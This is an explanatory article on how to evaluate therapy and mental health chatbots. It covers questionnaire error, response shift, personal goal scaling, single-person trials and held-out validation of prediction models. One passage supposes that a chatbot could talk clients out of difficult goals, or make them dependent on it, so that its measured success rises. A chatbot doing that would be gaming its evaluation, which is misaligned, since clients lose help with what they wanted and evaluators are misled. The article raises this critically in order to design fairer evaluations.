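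Marta's and Colin's scores each fell by seven points, which is more than measurement error can easily explain, and both finished below the cut-off. If their anxiety scores had also met the criteria, the NHS would count each as a "reliable recovery", a result it wants 53% of treated clients to reach by 2028–29. The calculation establishes that each of them changed, but not that the support system caused the change or that either got what they came for.

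Even the claim that somebody changed will sometimes be wrong. Among 1,000 clients whose depression stayed the same, measurement error alone would push about 25 over the threshold for improvement and another 25 over the threshold for worsening.

The 5.72-point threshold is based on the noise in the questionnaire, not on what clients care about, so GMJ News is mistaken to call a fall of that size "genuine progress". A client might care about a smaller change or not care about a larger one. Researchers have to ask patients what matters to them. For *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) interviewed 400 British primary care patients four times at two-week intervals, and had them fill in the questionnaires and rate their own change. In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) used such ratings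 from 1,122 trial participants to look for the change in score at which a patient has an even chance of feeling better. They estimated it separately for different starting scores, since a fall of five points may not mean the same to someone who starts at 25 as to someone who starts at 11.

### Seven scales and 52 symptoms

All of this assumes that the score measures depression. Fried's *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017) compared the content of seven common depression scales and found 52 different symptoms among them. Of these, 12% appeared in all seven scales and 40% appeared in just one. The average overlap between two scales was 0.36 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of symptoms both scales share divided by the number that appear in either.

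The seven did not include the PHQ-9, but the finding is still relevant to it. Its nine items follow the diagnostic manual closely, so it leaves out things that other scales include, such as loneliness, crying and irritability. Kroenke and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2001, arguing that a scale with extra symptoms might be worse at telling depression apart from anxiety or general distress. That defence is reasonable for a screening test but less convincing for evaluating a chatbot that many people open because they are lonely.

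Some of the differences come from how the scales were developed. The Montgomery–Åsberg scale, widely used in drug trials, consists of items chosen because they had been found to change during treatment. This makes the scale sensitive to change, but a treatment may look more effective on it than on a scale whose items were chosen for other reasons. Fried and colleagues add that observers' ratings generally show larger improvements than clients' own. Comparing a drug's published results with a therapy chatbot's could therefore favour the drug even if the two worked equally well.

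The usual argument for treating depression scales as interchangeable is that their scores correlate, but researchers disagree about how strongly. Kroenke and colleagues described the correlations as high, while Fried and colleagues report that they are often only around 0.5 and regularly much lower. Part of this disagreement may come from the samples, because correlations shrink when everyone in a study is about equally ill. At a correlation of 0.5, one scale accounts for a quarter of the variation in another, which shows that they have something in common but is too little to justify swapping one for the other.

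### What clients think the question means

The PHQ-9's instructions are about how often a problem has *bothered* the client, but the answer options, such as "several days", look like counts of how often the problem *occurred*. Someone who sleeps until noon every day and enjoys it should answer "not at all" if the question is about being bothered, but "nearly every day" if it is about occurrence.

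In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions* (December 2025), Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues gave versions of the PHQ-8, which omits the item on suicidal thoughts, to 503 members of the American public and 349 people with moderate to severe depression. They then asked participants how they had chosen their answers. In the clinical sample, only 11.7% (40 of 342) said they had gone mostly by how often the problems bothered them, as instructed. Another 47.1% had gone by how often the problems occurred, and 41.2% had considered both.

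The scoring behind the 11.7% may be a little too strict. Panayiotou and colleagues counted "both" as a misreading, but a person asked how often something bothered them could reasonably think that both matter. The result of a second test is harder to attribute to strict scoring. When asked to imagine oversleeping nearly every day without minding, 75.1% of the clinical sample gave the maximum score, and only 15.5% gave the intended zero.

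Clinicians may interpret scores differently from how clients mean them. In *Assessing the Construct Validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, Agrawal, McAuliffe and colleagues (2026) asked 1,408 outpatients how they had filled in the form, and 10.7% said they had answered purely by how severe their symptoms were. Of 87 mental health clinicians, 79.3% said they interpreted the score as severity.

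Differences in how people read the PHQ instructions may not change the scores much. In Panayiotou and colleagues' own data, total PHQ-8 scores did not differ between people who read the instructions differently, although several items correlated differently with matching items on another depression scale. In *An intensive longitudinal study on interpretation issues with the PHQ instructions*, Seizer and Schiepek (2026) had 23 depressed patients record their symptoms and how burdensome they were each day. Frequency and burden rose and fell together so closely that neither helped to predict the weekly PHQ-9 score once the other was known. The study was too small to establish whether some individuals were exceptions.

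If a client misreads a questionnaire the same way every time, the error has little effect on a before-and-after comparison, but a change in how the client interprets the questions can distort it.

### When treatment changes the answers

epocrates' *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Young and colleagues in which a small change in instructions lowered symptom scores without any treatment. The 200 participants, all with depression or anxiety, completed the PHQ-9 twice in one telephone call. Before the second round, interviewers stressed the word "bothered" to half of them and explained that a symptom should count only if it was bothersome. That group's scores fell by an average of 2.6 points, and more than half of the group dropped into a milder severity category. The other group's scores barely changed.

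Treatment can have a similar effect over several weeks by changing how people judge themselves, which is called response shift. Their scores can then change even if their symptoms stay the same. Suppose the system taught Marta not to worry about a bad night. She might then report less trouble with sleep while sleeping no more than before. Conversely, if Colin has learned to notice low moods that he used to ignore, his score will understate how much better he is.

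Whether a response shift counts as an error depends on what the treatment is for. Marta's lower score records a real benefit if the aim was for her to be less troubled by her nights, but not if she needed more sleep to drive safely to work. The NHS manual similarly warns that a client with PTSD may report fewer intrusive memories because therapy has worked, or because they have started avoiding everything that might remind them of the trauma. It tells therapists to check the answers to individual items to find out which.

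Researchers look for such problems by testing measurement invariance, which means that a scale measures the same construct in the same way on different occasions or in different groups. *Measuring depression over time . . . Or not?* (2016), another study by Fried and colleagues, tested four depression scales on 3,509 people whose depression was generally lifting and who were measured six weeks to two years apart. Each scale needed at least three factors, or clusters of items that tend to rise and fall together, to describe it, whereas a scale that measured a single thing would generally need only one. The clusters also changed over time, and the items became more consistent with one another as people recovered. A fall from 20 to 10 on such a scale may therefore not be a fall in one stable quantity.

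Response shift is only one possible cause. Depression studies often admit only people with high scores, which bunches the first scores together and weakens the correlations between items. Once some people recover and others don't, the scores spread out and the correlations strengthen, even if nobody has changed how they judge themselves. The wider spread of later scores in the 2016 study fits this explanation. Fried, Flake and Robinaugh also acknowledge that some studies have found invariance over time, though many have not.

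The 2016 study suggests a more modest reading of the total score, as a tally of symptoms that need not share a single cause. A price index similarly adds up the cost of a basket of goods without assuming that one factor sets every price. On this reading, the fall in Colin's score means that he reports fewer or less frequent symptoms, which is worthwhile. Because the tally depends on which symptoms the questionnaire includes, evaluators who read the score this way should report the individual items as well as the total.

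### What large trials can and cannot fix

Averaging scores across many people removes most of the random error. *Responsiveness and minimal clinically important difference of EQ-5D-5L*, a study of heart patients, gives the usual rule, which is to divide the threshold for one person by the square root of the number of people. For 100 clients, the 5.4-point threshold falls to about half a point, though a real trial needs a bigger difference than that because people also vary in how much they improve. A questionnaire that is too noisy to judge one client's progress can therefore still work well for comparing two groups. However, averaging does not remove errors that shift everyone's scores in the same direction. If a chatbot leads all its users to interpret "bothered" more strictly, a larger trial will not correct the resulting bias.

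Random assignment reduces the effect of some of these shared errors. Clients who start treatment at their worst tend to score lower later even if the treatment does nothing, but this happens in both groups, so it largely cancels when researchers compare them. Errors caused by a confusing instruction also largely cancel if it confuses both groups equally.

Response shift is different, because the treatment itself can cause it. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but only one group then spends eight weeks with the chatbot. Young and colleagues' trial was properly randomised, and it still produced a 2.6-point difference without any improvement in anyone's health. The randomisation correctly showed that the wording caused the difference.

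Researchers can reduce the danger by giving both groups an identical form outside the chatbot, so that the system being tested never explains the questions. This keeps the wording the same for both groups, but it doesn't correct for what clients have already learned about judging themselves. To address that, researchers need evidence that depends less on self-judgement, such as days worked. Kroenke, commenting on Young's trial, likewise advised clinicians to consider how well a person is functioning alongside their PHQ-9 score. The NHS asks about functioning separately because disability does not always lessen when symptoms do.

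Neither remedy can make up for questions missing from the questionnaire. A randomised trial of ten thousand people in Colin's position could measure the average fall in their PHQ-9 scores to within a fraction of a point without showing how many had made up their minds. The organisers could learn that only if they had asked each person at the start what they wanted.

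## Personal goals and single-person trials

In 1968 Kiresuk and Sherman proposed goal attainment scaling, a method for asking each client what they want and scoring the result. They designed it for mental health services, and therapists in physical rehabilitation now use it too. Clients' goals can differ too much for any standard questionnaire to cover them all. Of three people who have trouble planning and organising, one may want to pack a child's school bag with nothing missing, another to cook a meal unsupervised, and the third to return to work part-time.

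### Five levels of success

*Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation* (Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure. The client and therapist agree on a goal and narrow it to observable behaviour. Before treatment starts, they describe five possible results, scored from −2 (least favourable) to +2 (most favourable), with 0 as the level they expect the client to reach by an agreed date. Only one thing should change from level to level, such as how often the client does a task or how much help they need. If both changed, a client who did the task more often but with more help would fit none of the descriptions. On the agreed date, a rater picks the level that matches what the client is doing.

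Marta's scale for sleep might look like this:

| Score | Nights a week with at least six hours' sleep |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0 or 1 |
| −1 | 2 or 3 |
| 0 | 4 or 5 |
| +1 | 6 |
| +2 | 7 |

If she starts at two nights a week, her starting score is −1, which leaves a lower score to record if she gets worse. She should also keep a diary. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues suggest that a diary of anger outbursts could be more reliable than asking clients whether they now manage their anger 75% of the time, and the same reasoning applies to sleep.

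Colin's goal is harder to scale, because he will either have decided about his marriage or not. He might be helped by a method from therapists who treat chronic pain, who list several behaviours and define the levels by how many have changed. Colin could list the steps he has been avoiding, such as telling his wife that he is unhappy or working out what it would cost to live alone. His score would then show whether he was getting closer to a decision, but not whether the decision was good.

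Most clients have more than one goal. Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling*, give Kiresuk and Sherman's formula for combining them into a single T-score:

T = 50 + 10 Σwᵢxᵢ / √((1 − ρ) Σwᵢ² + ρ (Σwᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is the score on goal i, wᵢ is the weight given to that goal, and ρ is the assumed correlation between scores on different goals, usually set to 0.3. Suppose Marta has three goals (sleep, work and swimming again), each with a weight of 1, and scores +1, +1 and 0. The top of the fraction is 10 × 2 = 20. The bottom is √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = √4.8, or about 2.19. Her T-score is 50 + 20/2.19, or about 59.

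The denominator is the standard deviation that the weighted total would have if each goal score had a standard deviation of 1. If the expected levels are right on average, T-scores should therefore average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The assumed correlation makes a modest difference. Marta's T-score would be 61.5 with a correlation of 0 and 57.8 with a correlation of 0.6.

A T-score of 50 means a client did as well as expected, which may be a large improvement. If Marta started at −1 on all three goals, her initial T-score was about 36, so she has gained 23 points. That gain is less exact than it looks, because the formula treats every step as equal, but going from five good nights to six may be much harder than going from three to four.

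Raters usually agree on the scores. Gaasterland and colleagues found 12 studies that tested this, and most reported high agreement, often 0.9 or more, where 1 is perfect. The lowest agreement, 0.48, was between treating therapists and assessors who did not know which treatment patients had received, which is also the comparison most relevant to therapy. Their T-scores differed by only 1.5 points on average, but could easily differ by 20 for an individual patient. Differences that large may be acceptable when comparing two large groups, but they make an individual client's score unreliable.

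Professionals also find it easier to agree on a score than on a goal. In a panic disorder trial that Gaasterland and colleagues include, different professionals chose goals for the same patients, and their choices matched only 43% to 57% of the time. The scores therefore depend heavily on who sets the goals and how carefully they write the scale. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues describe a review of trials in children's rehabilitation in which the scales scored an average of 4.7 out of 17 for quality. The scales in well-designed trials were no better than those in poorly designed ones, so careful randomisation does not guarantee carefully written goals.

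### Problems and goals in clients' own words

Writing five levels for every goal takes time and training. A quicker method is to have clients write down a problem or goal and rate it repeatedly. In PSYCHLOPS, a short questionnaire from King's College London, clients describe the problem or problems that trouble them most and how these affect their lives. They score their answers and rate their wellbeing before, during and after therapy.

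PSYCHLOPS's developers report a test–retest reliability of 0.70, lower than the PHQ-9's 0.84 but still usable. Scores fell during therapy by 1.53 and 1.61 standard deviations in two British validation studies, and a change above 0.8 generally counts as large. Sales, Faisca and colleagues (2021), in *The psychometric properties of PSYCHLOPS, an individualized patient‐reported outcome measure*, pooled six samples with 939 patients and found a similar fall of 1.48.

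Before-and-after scores on PSYCHLOPS call for caution for two reasons. The questionnaire asks about clients' worst problems at the start, which are likely to ease somewhat anyway, and many clients never gave a final score. *Measuring Psychological Change during Cognitive Behaviour Therapy in Primary Care* reports completion rates of 47% and 34% in earlier validation studies.

PSYCHLOPS may also be less individual than it looks. Its scores correlate at 0.61 with those of CORE-OM, a general questionnaire about psychological distress, and Sales and colleagues found that its items behaved like measures of a single trait, which they call "personal distress". Clients write about very different problems, but a client who feels better overall may rate all of their own problems as less severe. The total score is therefore a more dependable measure of distress, but less useful for finding out whether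 Colin has made progress with his problem.

The Goal-Based Outcome tool, widely used in children's mental health services in England, is simpler still. A young person sets up to three goals and rates each from 0 (not met at all) to 10 (fully met). *Test–retest stability, convergent validity, and sensitivity to change for the Goal‐Based Outcome* (Duncan, Cooper and Saxon, 2022) examined the tool in a randomised trial that assigned 329 distressed pupils at 18 London schools to either counselling plus the school's usual pastoral care or pastoral care alone. The pupils' goals included feeling more confident and getting on better with family members.

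The researchers counted pupils as improved after 12 weeks if at least one goal had risen by three points or more and none had fallen that far. They also counted reliable improvement on a standard distress questionnaire.

| | Counselling | Pastoral care alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved on personal goals | 81.0% | 47.5% | 33.5 points |
| Improved on distress questionnaire | 31.7% | 21.7% | 10.0 points |

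Anyone who plans to evaluate a chatbot by asking its users about their goals should worry that 47.5% of the pupils met the test for improvement without any counselling. With no comparison group, researchers would have credited the counselling with the full 81%, but the trial supports crediting it with about 33 percentage points.

Even so, the gap between the groups was over three times as large on personal goals as on the questionnaire. Counselling may have helped with things the questionnaire did not cover, which is how Duncan and colleagues interpret the gap. But the pupils knew which group they were in, and some may have felt that they should have made progress after ten sessions. That feeling could easily affect how they rated a goal such as "feel more confident", but it would be less likely to affect Marta's diary.

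Correlations between goal ratings and standard scales are hard to interpret. In the school trial, changes in the two had correlations of up to 0.38. CORC's *Goal Based Outcomes*, a guide from a British group that collects data on children's mental health care, says that other studies found no significant correlation with symptom measures and suggests that goals may capture changes those measures miss. That may well be right, but a measure with a lot of random error would also have low correlations. A very high correlation wouldn't support using goal ratings either, because it would make them redundant.

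*Are We Comparing Apples with Oranges?* shows how measures can disagree about the same person. It covers 572 adolescents with anxiety or depression who were scored on symptoms, daily functioning and their own goals. About 70% improved on their goals, 43% on symptoms and 29% on functioning, but only 16% improved on all three. More than a quarter improved only on their goals. In a larger group from the same study, two symptom questionnaires disagreed in nearly a third of cases, so personal goals are not the only source of disagreement. Most of the 15,352 adolescents who met the study's criteria for age and severity had incomplete scores, so the 572 may not be representative.

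### Trials with one person

Even a perfect goal score does not show how Marta would have slept without the support system. An evaluator can try to find out with a single-person trial, often called an N-of-1 trial, which compares her weeks with support to her weeks without it. The outcome has to be measurable many times, so a nightly sleep diary is ideal, while a goal that Marta reaches either once or never is nearly useless.

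The evaluator starts with a baseline, a run of measurements taken before support begins. If Marta slept well on two nights a week for a month, and then on five nights a week as soon as support began, the support is a plausible cause. If she had already improved from two nights to three and then four before it began, she might have reached five without it.

A baseline does not rule out coincidence. Marta may have signed up in the week her noisy neighbour moved out, for example. To address this, the evaluator can choose the start date at random. Suppose Marta keeps the diary for eight weeks, and the evaluator draws one of 20 possible start dates. Afterwards, the evaluator calculates how much better she slept after the real start date than before it, then does the same for each of the other 19 dates. If support made no difference, the real date would have only a 1 in 20 chance of showing the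 largest improvement. If Colin also took part, with his own randomly chosen date, the chance of this happening for both of them would be 1 in 400.

Another design compares periods with and without support, ideally in random order. This works well for a treatment whose effects appear and disappear quickly. A patient could take a painkiller in some weeks and a placebo in others, with gaps in between for the drug to leave the body. After several rounds, the patient would know fairly well whether the drug worked for them, which an ordinary trial cannot establish.

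Therapy usually aims for lasting effects, which make this design unreliable. Suppose the system teaches Marta in the second week to get up at the same time every day, and this gives her three more good nights a week. When the evaluator switches the system off, she keeps the habit and still sleeps well. Her weeks with and without support now look the same, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the system does nothing. No gap between the periods is long enough to fix this, because nobody would ask Marta to unlearn the habit.

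Comparing alternating periods with and without a chatbot can also overstate its benefit. A client who has come to depend on nightly conversations with it may sleep badly when it is taken away and better when it is returned, which would look like a large, repeatable benefit. An evaluator who relied on this design would therefore tend to prefer a chatbot that people cannot do without to one that teaches them to manage alone.

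Staggered start dates avoid the problem because nobody has to stop. If six clients begin in six different weeks, and each starts to improve soon after their own start date, an outside event is unlikely to explain all six improvements. The evaluator can also stagger goals within one person, starting support for Marta's sleep in week three and support for her return to work in week six. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues cite a study of young people with brain injuries that staggered both people and goals, with random timing. The participants' goals included riding a bike, reading a watch and tying their shoes.

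Staggering works best when effects are prompt and goals are separate. Learning to ride a bike does little to help someone tell the time, but better sleep may well help Marta return to work before anyone has discussed her job. The evaluator might then dismiss a real benefit as coincidence because the work goal improved before support for it began. Slow effects are even harder to detect. If Marta improves gradually over two months, her real start date will barely stand out from the other 19. When effects are this slow, evaluators have to randomise different people to support or a comparison and accept an average result across them.

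Evaluators can still use on-off designs for small parts of a system whose effects should fade within a day. For example, a chatbot could send Marta a bedtime reminder on randomly chosen evenings, and she could record when she went to bed each night. After 60 evenings, there would be about 30 with a reminder and 30 without. Comparing them would show whether the reminders get her to bed earlier, but not whether the support as a whole has changed her life.

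Pooling many single-person trials gives both an average effect and a better estimate for each individual. Suppose Marta's data suggest that support gives her three extra good nights a week, while the average across all clients is one. Part of her unusually good result is probably luck. If the error in individual results is about as large as the real differences between clients, the best estimate for Marta is halfway between the two figures, at two nights. With more data from Marta, the estimate would move closer to her own result. Pooled data can also help evaluators judge whether treatment effects really differ between people, but only if they first allow for the error in individual results.

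### Comparing a client with earlier clients

Most clients will never take part in a single-person trial, but their therapists can still check whether treatment is working by comparing their scores with those of earlier clients. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews systems that do this automatically.

The software uses records of past clients to draw an expected recovery curve, with a band around it for ordinary ups and downs. Suppose clients who began with Colin's score of 16 typically scored about 13 by the fourth session, and few scored above 17. If Colin scores 19, the software warns his therapist that he is "not on track". Some systems also provide clinical support tools, such as extra questionnaires and advice, to help the therapist find out what has gone wrong. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy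 Training* (Boswell, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of discovering that a client has recently lost much of their social support.

Therapists need the warnings because they are bad at spotting when treatment is failing. In one study that de Jong and colleagues describe, therapists predicted that 3 of their 550 clients would get worse, but 40 did.

Feedback improves symptoms slightly. The largest meta-analysis in the review, which combined 58 studies with 21,699 people, found an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). That is about three-quarters of a point on the PHQ-9 if its scores have a standard deviation of 5. The benefit was only slightly larger (0.17) for clients who were not on track, although analyses of systems that added clinical support tools found benefits of 0.35 to 0.49 for this group.

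Even these modest averages depend on which studies reviewers include. Three meta-analyses of the same simple feedback system found average effects of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.13. Most of the trials also measured success with the same questionnaire that supplied the feedback, so some of the benefit could be response shift, a change in how people judge their condition rather than in the condition itself. In some studies of people with severe disorders, feedback had no benefit or may have done harm.

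The effect may be small partly because therapists often ignore the feedback. In one trial, a third never opened a report. An AI system would at least read every score, and could change its approach the same evening. But de Jong and colleagues also describe research in which warnings alone did not help and could demoralise therapists who had no instructions on how to respond. So developers would have to show that their system does something useful when a client falls behind, such as bringing in a human.

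An expected recovery curve shows how other people fared during treatment. It is also easy to mistake for evidence that treatment works, but it doesn't show how Colin would have fared without treatment. If the curve came from clinic patients who were more severely ill, it may not suit a chatbot's users. And because it usually tracks a standard score rather than a personal goal, Colin could stay on track for two years without making any decisions.

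### Who chooses the goal

If a therapist sets every expected level one step too low, a client with three goals who does exactly as well as should have been expected scores +1 on each, and their T-score is 64 instead of 50. *Are We Comparing Apples with Oranges?* raises the possibility that easy goals explain part of the 70% success rate among the adolescents it studied.

Random assignment mostly solves the problem of easy goals if people set the goals before anyone knows who will get which treatment. Both groups then have equally easy goals, and the result depends only on the difference between the groups. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues recommend this order, and recommend that different staff write the scales, check them, provide the treatment and score the results. Very easy goals are still a problem, because if everyone in both groups reaches +2, the trial cannot detect a benefit.

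Comparing results from different trials is harder. A T-score of 60 in one trial and 55 in another may only show that the therapists in the second trial set more ambitious goals. No formula can correct for that, so nobody should rank chatbots by T-scores from separate trials. Within one randomised trial, though, T-scores can still show whether people who got the system achieved more of what they wanted. Researchers who also want to compare their result with other trials can add a standard questionnaire.

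Goals also change during therapy, often for good reasons. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues mention a patient whose goal was to walk to the bakery and who now bakes their own bread, and another who planned on adapted employment but enrolled at university. On the original scales, both might count as failures. Similarly, Colin may realise that he wants to try to repair his marriage before making a decision about it. But if clients can replace any goal that is going badly, almost all of them will eventually be scored as successes. A sensible compromise is to score the original goals for the main result, as the school trial did, and to report new goals separately, with the date and the client's reason for the change.

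All of these problems get worse when the system under evaluation helps to choose the goals. Gaasterland, Sales, de Jong and their colleagues reviewed or pooled studies of goal scaling, PSYCHLOPS and progress feedback, but those studies concern treatment by people or with drugs, so they offer no direct evidence about goals that an AI system helps to choose. For example, Colin says he wants to decide about his marriage, and the chatbot suggests that he start with something more manageable, such as ten minutes of breathing exercises a day. He agrees, does the exercises and reaches his goal. If developers keep the version of the chatbot with the highest success rate, they may be keeping the one that is best at talking people out of difficult goals.

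A ban on suggestions would be too strict, because good human therapists negotiate goals too. When a patient's aim is unrealistic, some therapists set it as the +2 level and put a more achievable result at 0, so that they and the patient can work towards the same goal. Human researchers also steer patients' choice of goals. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues explain that in a trial the goal has to suit the treatment, so a patient in a study of planning skills may have to work on budgeting even if their social life matters more to them.

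Randomising participants after they set goals corrects for goals that anyone could reach unaided, because the comparison group will reach them too, but not for goals that the system picked because it is good at them. If the chatbot steers everyone towards breathing exercises and then coaches only half of them, the coached half will do more breathing exercises. The trial will show a real benefit, but one that few participants were looking for.

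The best protection is to have someone else ask about goals first, as in the school trial, where pupils set their goals with an assessor instead of their counsellor. An evaluator of a chatbot could likewise write down each client's goals in the client's own words before the first conversation, then score those goals at the end, even if the client and the chatbot have since agreed on different ones. Colin's breathing exercises would then count as progress only if they had helped him with his marriage.

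## Held-out validation studies and how they detect overfitting

A good result in one group of people may not recur in the next, whether evaluators score clients on a questionnaire or on the clients' own goals. A held-out test estimates how much of the result will carry over to people whose data the developers did not use.

### Why performance falls on new data

Suppose an intake form has 200 questions, none related to whether a client recovers. In any one group of clients, about ten of the answers will still correlate with recovery at the usual 5% significance level. A model built on those ten questions will seem to predict recovery in that group but fail in the next, because the correlations were due to chance.

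Developers can measure overfitting by setting some clients aside before they fit the model, then checking how much less accurate it is on those clients than on the ones it was fitted to. When they have too few clients to set many aside, they usually use cross-validation. They divide the clients into, say, ten parts, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Then they average the ten results.

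Cross-validation works only if, in each round, developers redo every step that learns from the data. If they use all the clients to pick the ten best questions and cross-validate afterwards, the test clients have already influenced the choice, so useless questions will appear to work. In *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Kravchenko, Halvorsen and colleagues (2026) avoided this mistake when trying to predict which of 1,790 patients at a Stockholm clinic would improve in online cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In each round, they chose predictors, filled in missing answers and rescaled the numbers without using the patients they were about to test.

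### What to hold out

Developers also have to decide what to hold out, and each choice answers a different question.

| Held out | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| Messages | Does the system work on new messages from the same clients? |
| Clients | Does it work on new clients of the same therapists and clinics? |
| Therapists or clinics | Does it work where other people provide the care? |
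| The most recent clients | Does it keep working as the service changes? |
| A whole study | Does it work on people whom other researchers recruited and treated differently? |

Splitting messages at random is usually a mistake because messages from the same person can end up in both the training set and the held-out set. For example, the developers of a system meant to detect depression from a single message might have 20 messages from each of 100 clients, half of whom are depressed, and hold out a fifth of the messages. If Marta, one of the depressed clients, mentions swimming in messages that fall in both sets, the system can learn to associate swimming with depression. That would help it classify Marta's held-out messages, but not messages from other people.

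In the extreme case, the system learns nothing about depression and only recognises who wrote each message. If it recognises the writer 90% of the time and guesses otherwise, its accuracy will be 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 95%, on the held-out messages but only 50% on messages from new clients. Keeping everything from one client on the same side of the split, including repeated questionnaires and recordings, prevents this inflated accuracy.

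Voice recordings also identify the speaker. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviews 68 studies that looked for signs of depression and other conditions in speech. In one small dataset, Hartnagel and colleagues found that models fitted to a patient's own recordings predicted that patient's depression better than models applied to new people, which performed close to chance. Vilenchik and colleagues found that the main differences between their recordings reflected the speaker's sex and identity, not depression.

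A model that works only for people it already has data on can still be useful. If Marta wanted an app to track her mood from her voice, its developers could fit it to her first month of recordings and test it on her second. But that test wouldn't justify advertising the app as a way to detect depression in strangers.

Only 2 of the 68 studies tested their results on an independent sample. Another 3 held out part of their own data, 60 relied on cross-validation or similar resampling, and 3 built no predictive model. Some findings, such as slower speech and longer pauses in depressed people, recurred across countries, so there is probably something real to detect. But some studies report accuracy above 90%, and without an independent sample nobody can tell how much of that accuracy would remain with new people.

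Holding out therapists helps detect whether a system predicts outcomes by recognising the therapist. If one therapist's clients tend to do well, a system fitted to session transcripts can learn to predict success whenever her turns of phrase appear. Testing the system on her new clients would not expose this, but testing it on clients of a therapist who was absent from the training data would.

Even held-out clinics can be too similar to the training clinics to test a model rigorously. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, fitted a model to data from 594 people with established schizophrenia to predict how severe their symptoms would be three months later. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with actual severity at seven clinics held out from the same study, but only 0.40 in a European study of people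 in their first episode of psychosis. Clinics in one study share a protocol and have similar patients, which probably explains much of the difference.

Splitting the data by date imitates what happens when a clinic starts using a model. Kravchenko and colleagues fitted their models to patients treated up to 2017 and tested them on the 356 most recent patients. The models ranked later patients at least as well as earlier ones, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.75, compared with 0.69 to 0.70 in cross-validation. But the later patients were more severely ill, and only 57% of them improved, compared with 64% of the earlier group. The models therefore predicted improvement too often. A clinic that offered extra help to everyone with a predicted chance of improvement below 50% would have missed some people who needed it.

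### Five schizophrenia trials

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tested models from one clinical trial on data from another. The data came from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, all funded by the same company. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode of schizophrenia, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one older adults and one teenagers. All five compared a drug with a placebo and used the same symptom scale, so they were more alike than most clinics would be.

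The researchers used data from 1,513 patients who had symptom scores at the start and after four weeks. They gave each model 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and treatment received. Each model predicted whether a patient would be in remission at four weeks, meaning that the main symptoms were mild or absent. The models used elastic net, a type of regression that limits overfitting by shrinking the weights of weak predictors, often to zero.

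The researchers measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that guesses at random or predicts remission for everyone scores 0.50, no matter how common remission is.

| Patients used for the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used to fit the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
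| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after fitting to the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The models started 0.22 above chance. More than half of that margin (0.12) disappeared in cross-validation, where the test patients came from the same trial, so ordinary overfitting explains that loss. Testing the models on a different trial removed another 0.06, leaving 0.04. Pooling four trials gave the models more patients and more variety to learn from, but did not help. The pattern was the same with other definitions of success and with random forests, a method that averages many decision trees and can pick up more complicated relationships.

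Chekroud and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The patients may have differed too much between trials, although the models did little better between the most similar ones. The trials may not have recorded what matters, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on how each trial was run, and a model fitted to one trial cannot learn the effect of something that was the same for everyone in it.

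A simpler explanation is that 217 predictors were too many. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, using 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive. They kept 33 predictors: the 30 items of the symptom scale, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo. Then they added columns of random numbers until they had as many predictors as the earlier study. They mixed patients from all the trials before splitting the data, so differences between trials could not explain a failure.

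The random numbers alone caused most of the drop in accuracy. The balanced accuracy of random forests fell from 0.61 to 0.53, and that of elastic net from 0.58 to 0.54. With only the 33 real predictors, a combination of five methods reached 0.60 after training on 384 patients and 0.63 after training on 4,384. It reached 0.68 on three further trials that the researchers had kept out of training.

This is good evidence that surplus predictors were enough to cause the failure, but differences between trials may have contributed too. The 33 predictors may also have had an advantage, because Hieronymus and colleagues chose them partly for their promise in earlier analyses.

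A balanced accuracy of 0.68 is still modest. About 39% of patients in the three further trials went into remission. If sensitivity and specificity were both 68%, 58% of the patients predicted to go into remission would do so. A psychiatrist would be unwise to choose a treatment on that basis.

### Predicting severity and predicting benefit

Some psychiatric models remain accurate in new places. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, fitted a model to 366 depressed inpatients in Münster, Germany. They kept five of 76 variables: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, physical symptoms and emotional abuse in childhood. They then tested the model on nine other samples with more than 2,600 people, including inpatients, outpatients and members of the general public who had once been diagnosed with depression.

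The correlation between predicted and actual severity averaged 0.60. It ranged from 0.48 in the general public, where only two of the five variables were available, to 0.73 in other inpatients at the Münster hospital. Richter and colleagues also describe the average result as an accuracy of 80%, but they calculated that figure with a conversion formula (50 + 50 × 0.60), not by counting the patients whom the model classified correctly.

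Five predictors leave much less room for overfitting than 217, which probably helped. The task was also easier, because the model estimated how depressed people were at the time of the assessment rather than forecasting what treatment would do for them. Someone who is very depressed is also likely to be functioning badly and to describe themselves as anxious and moody on a personality questionnaire. This overlap cannot be the whole explanation, since the researchers report that the model still generalised without neuroticism and functioning.

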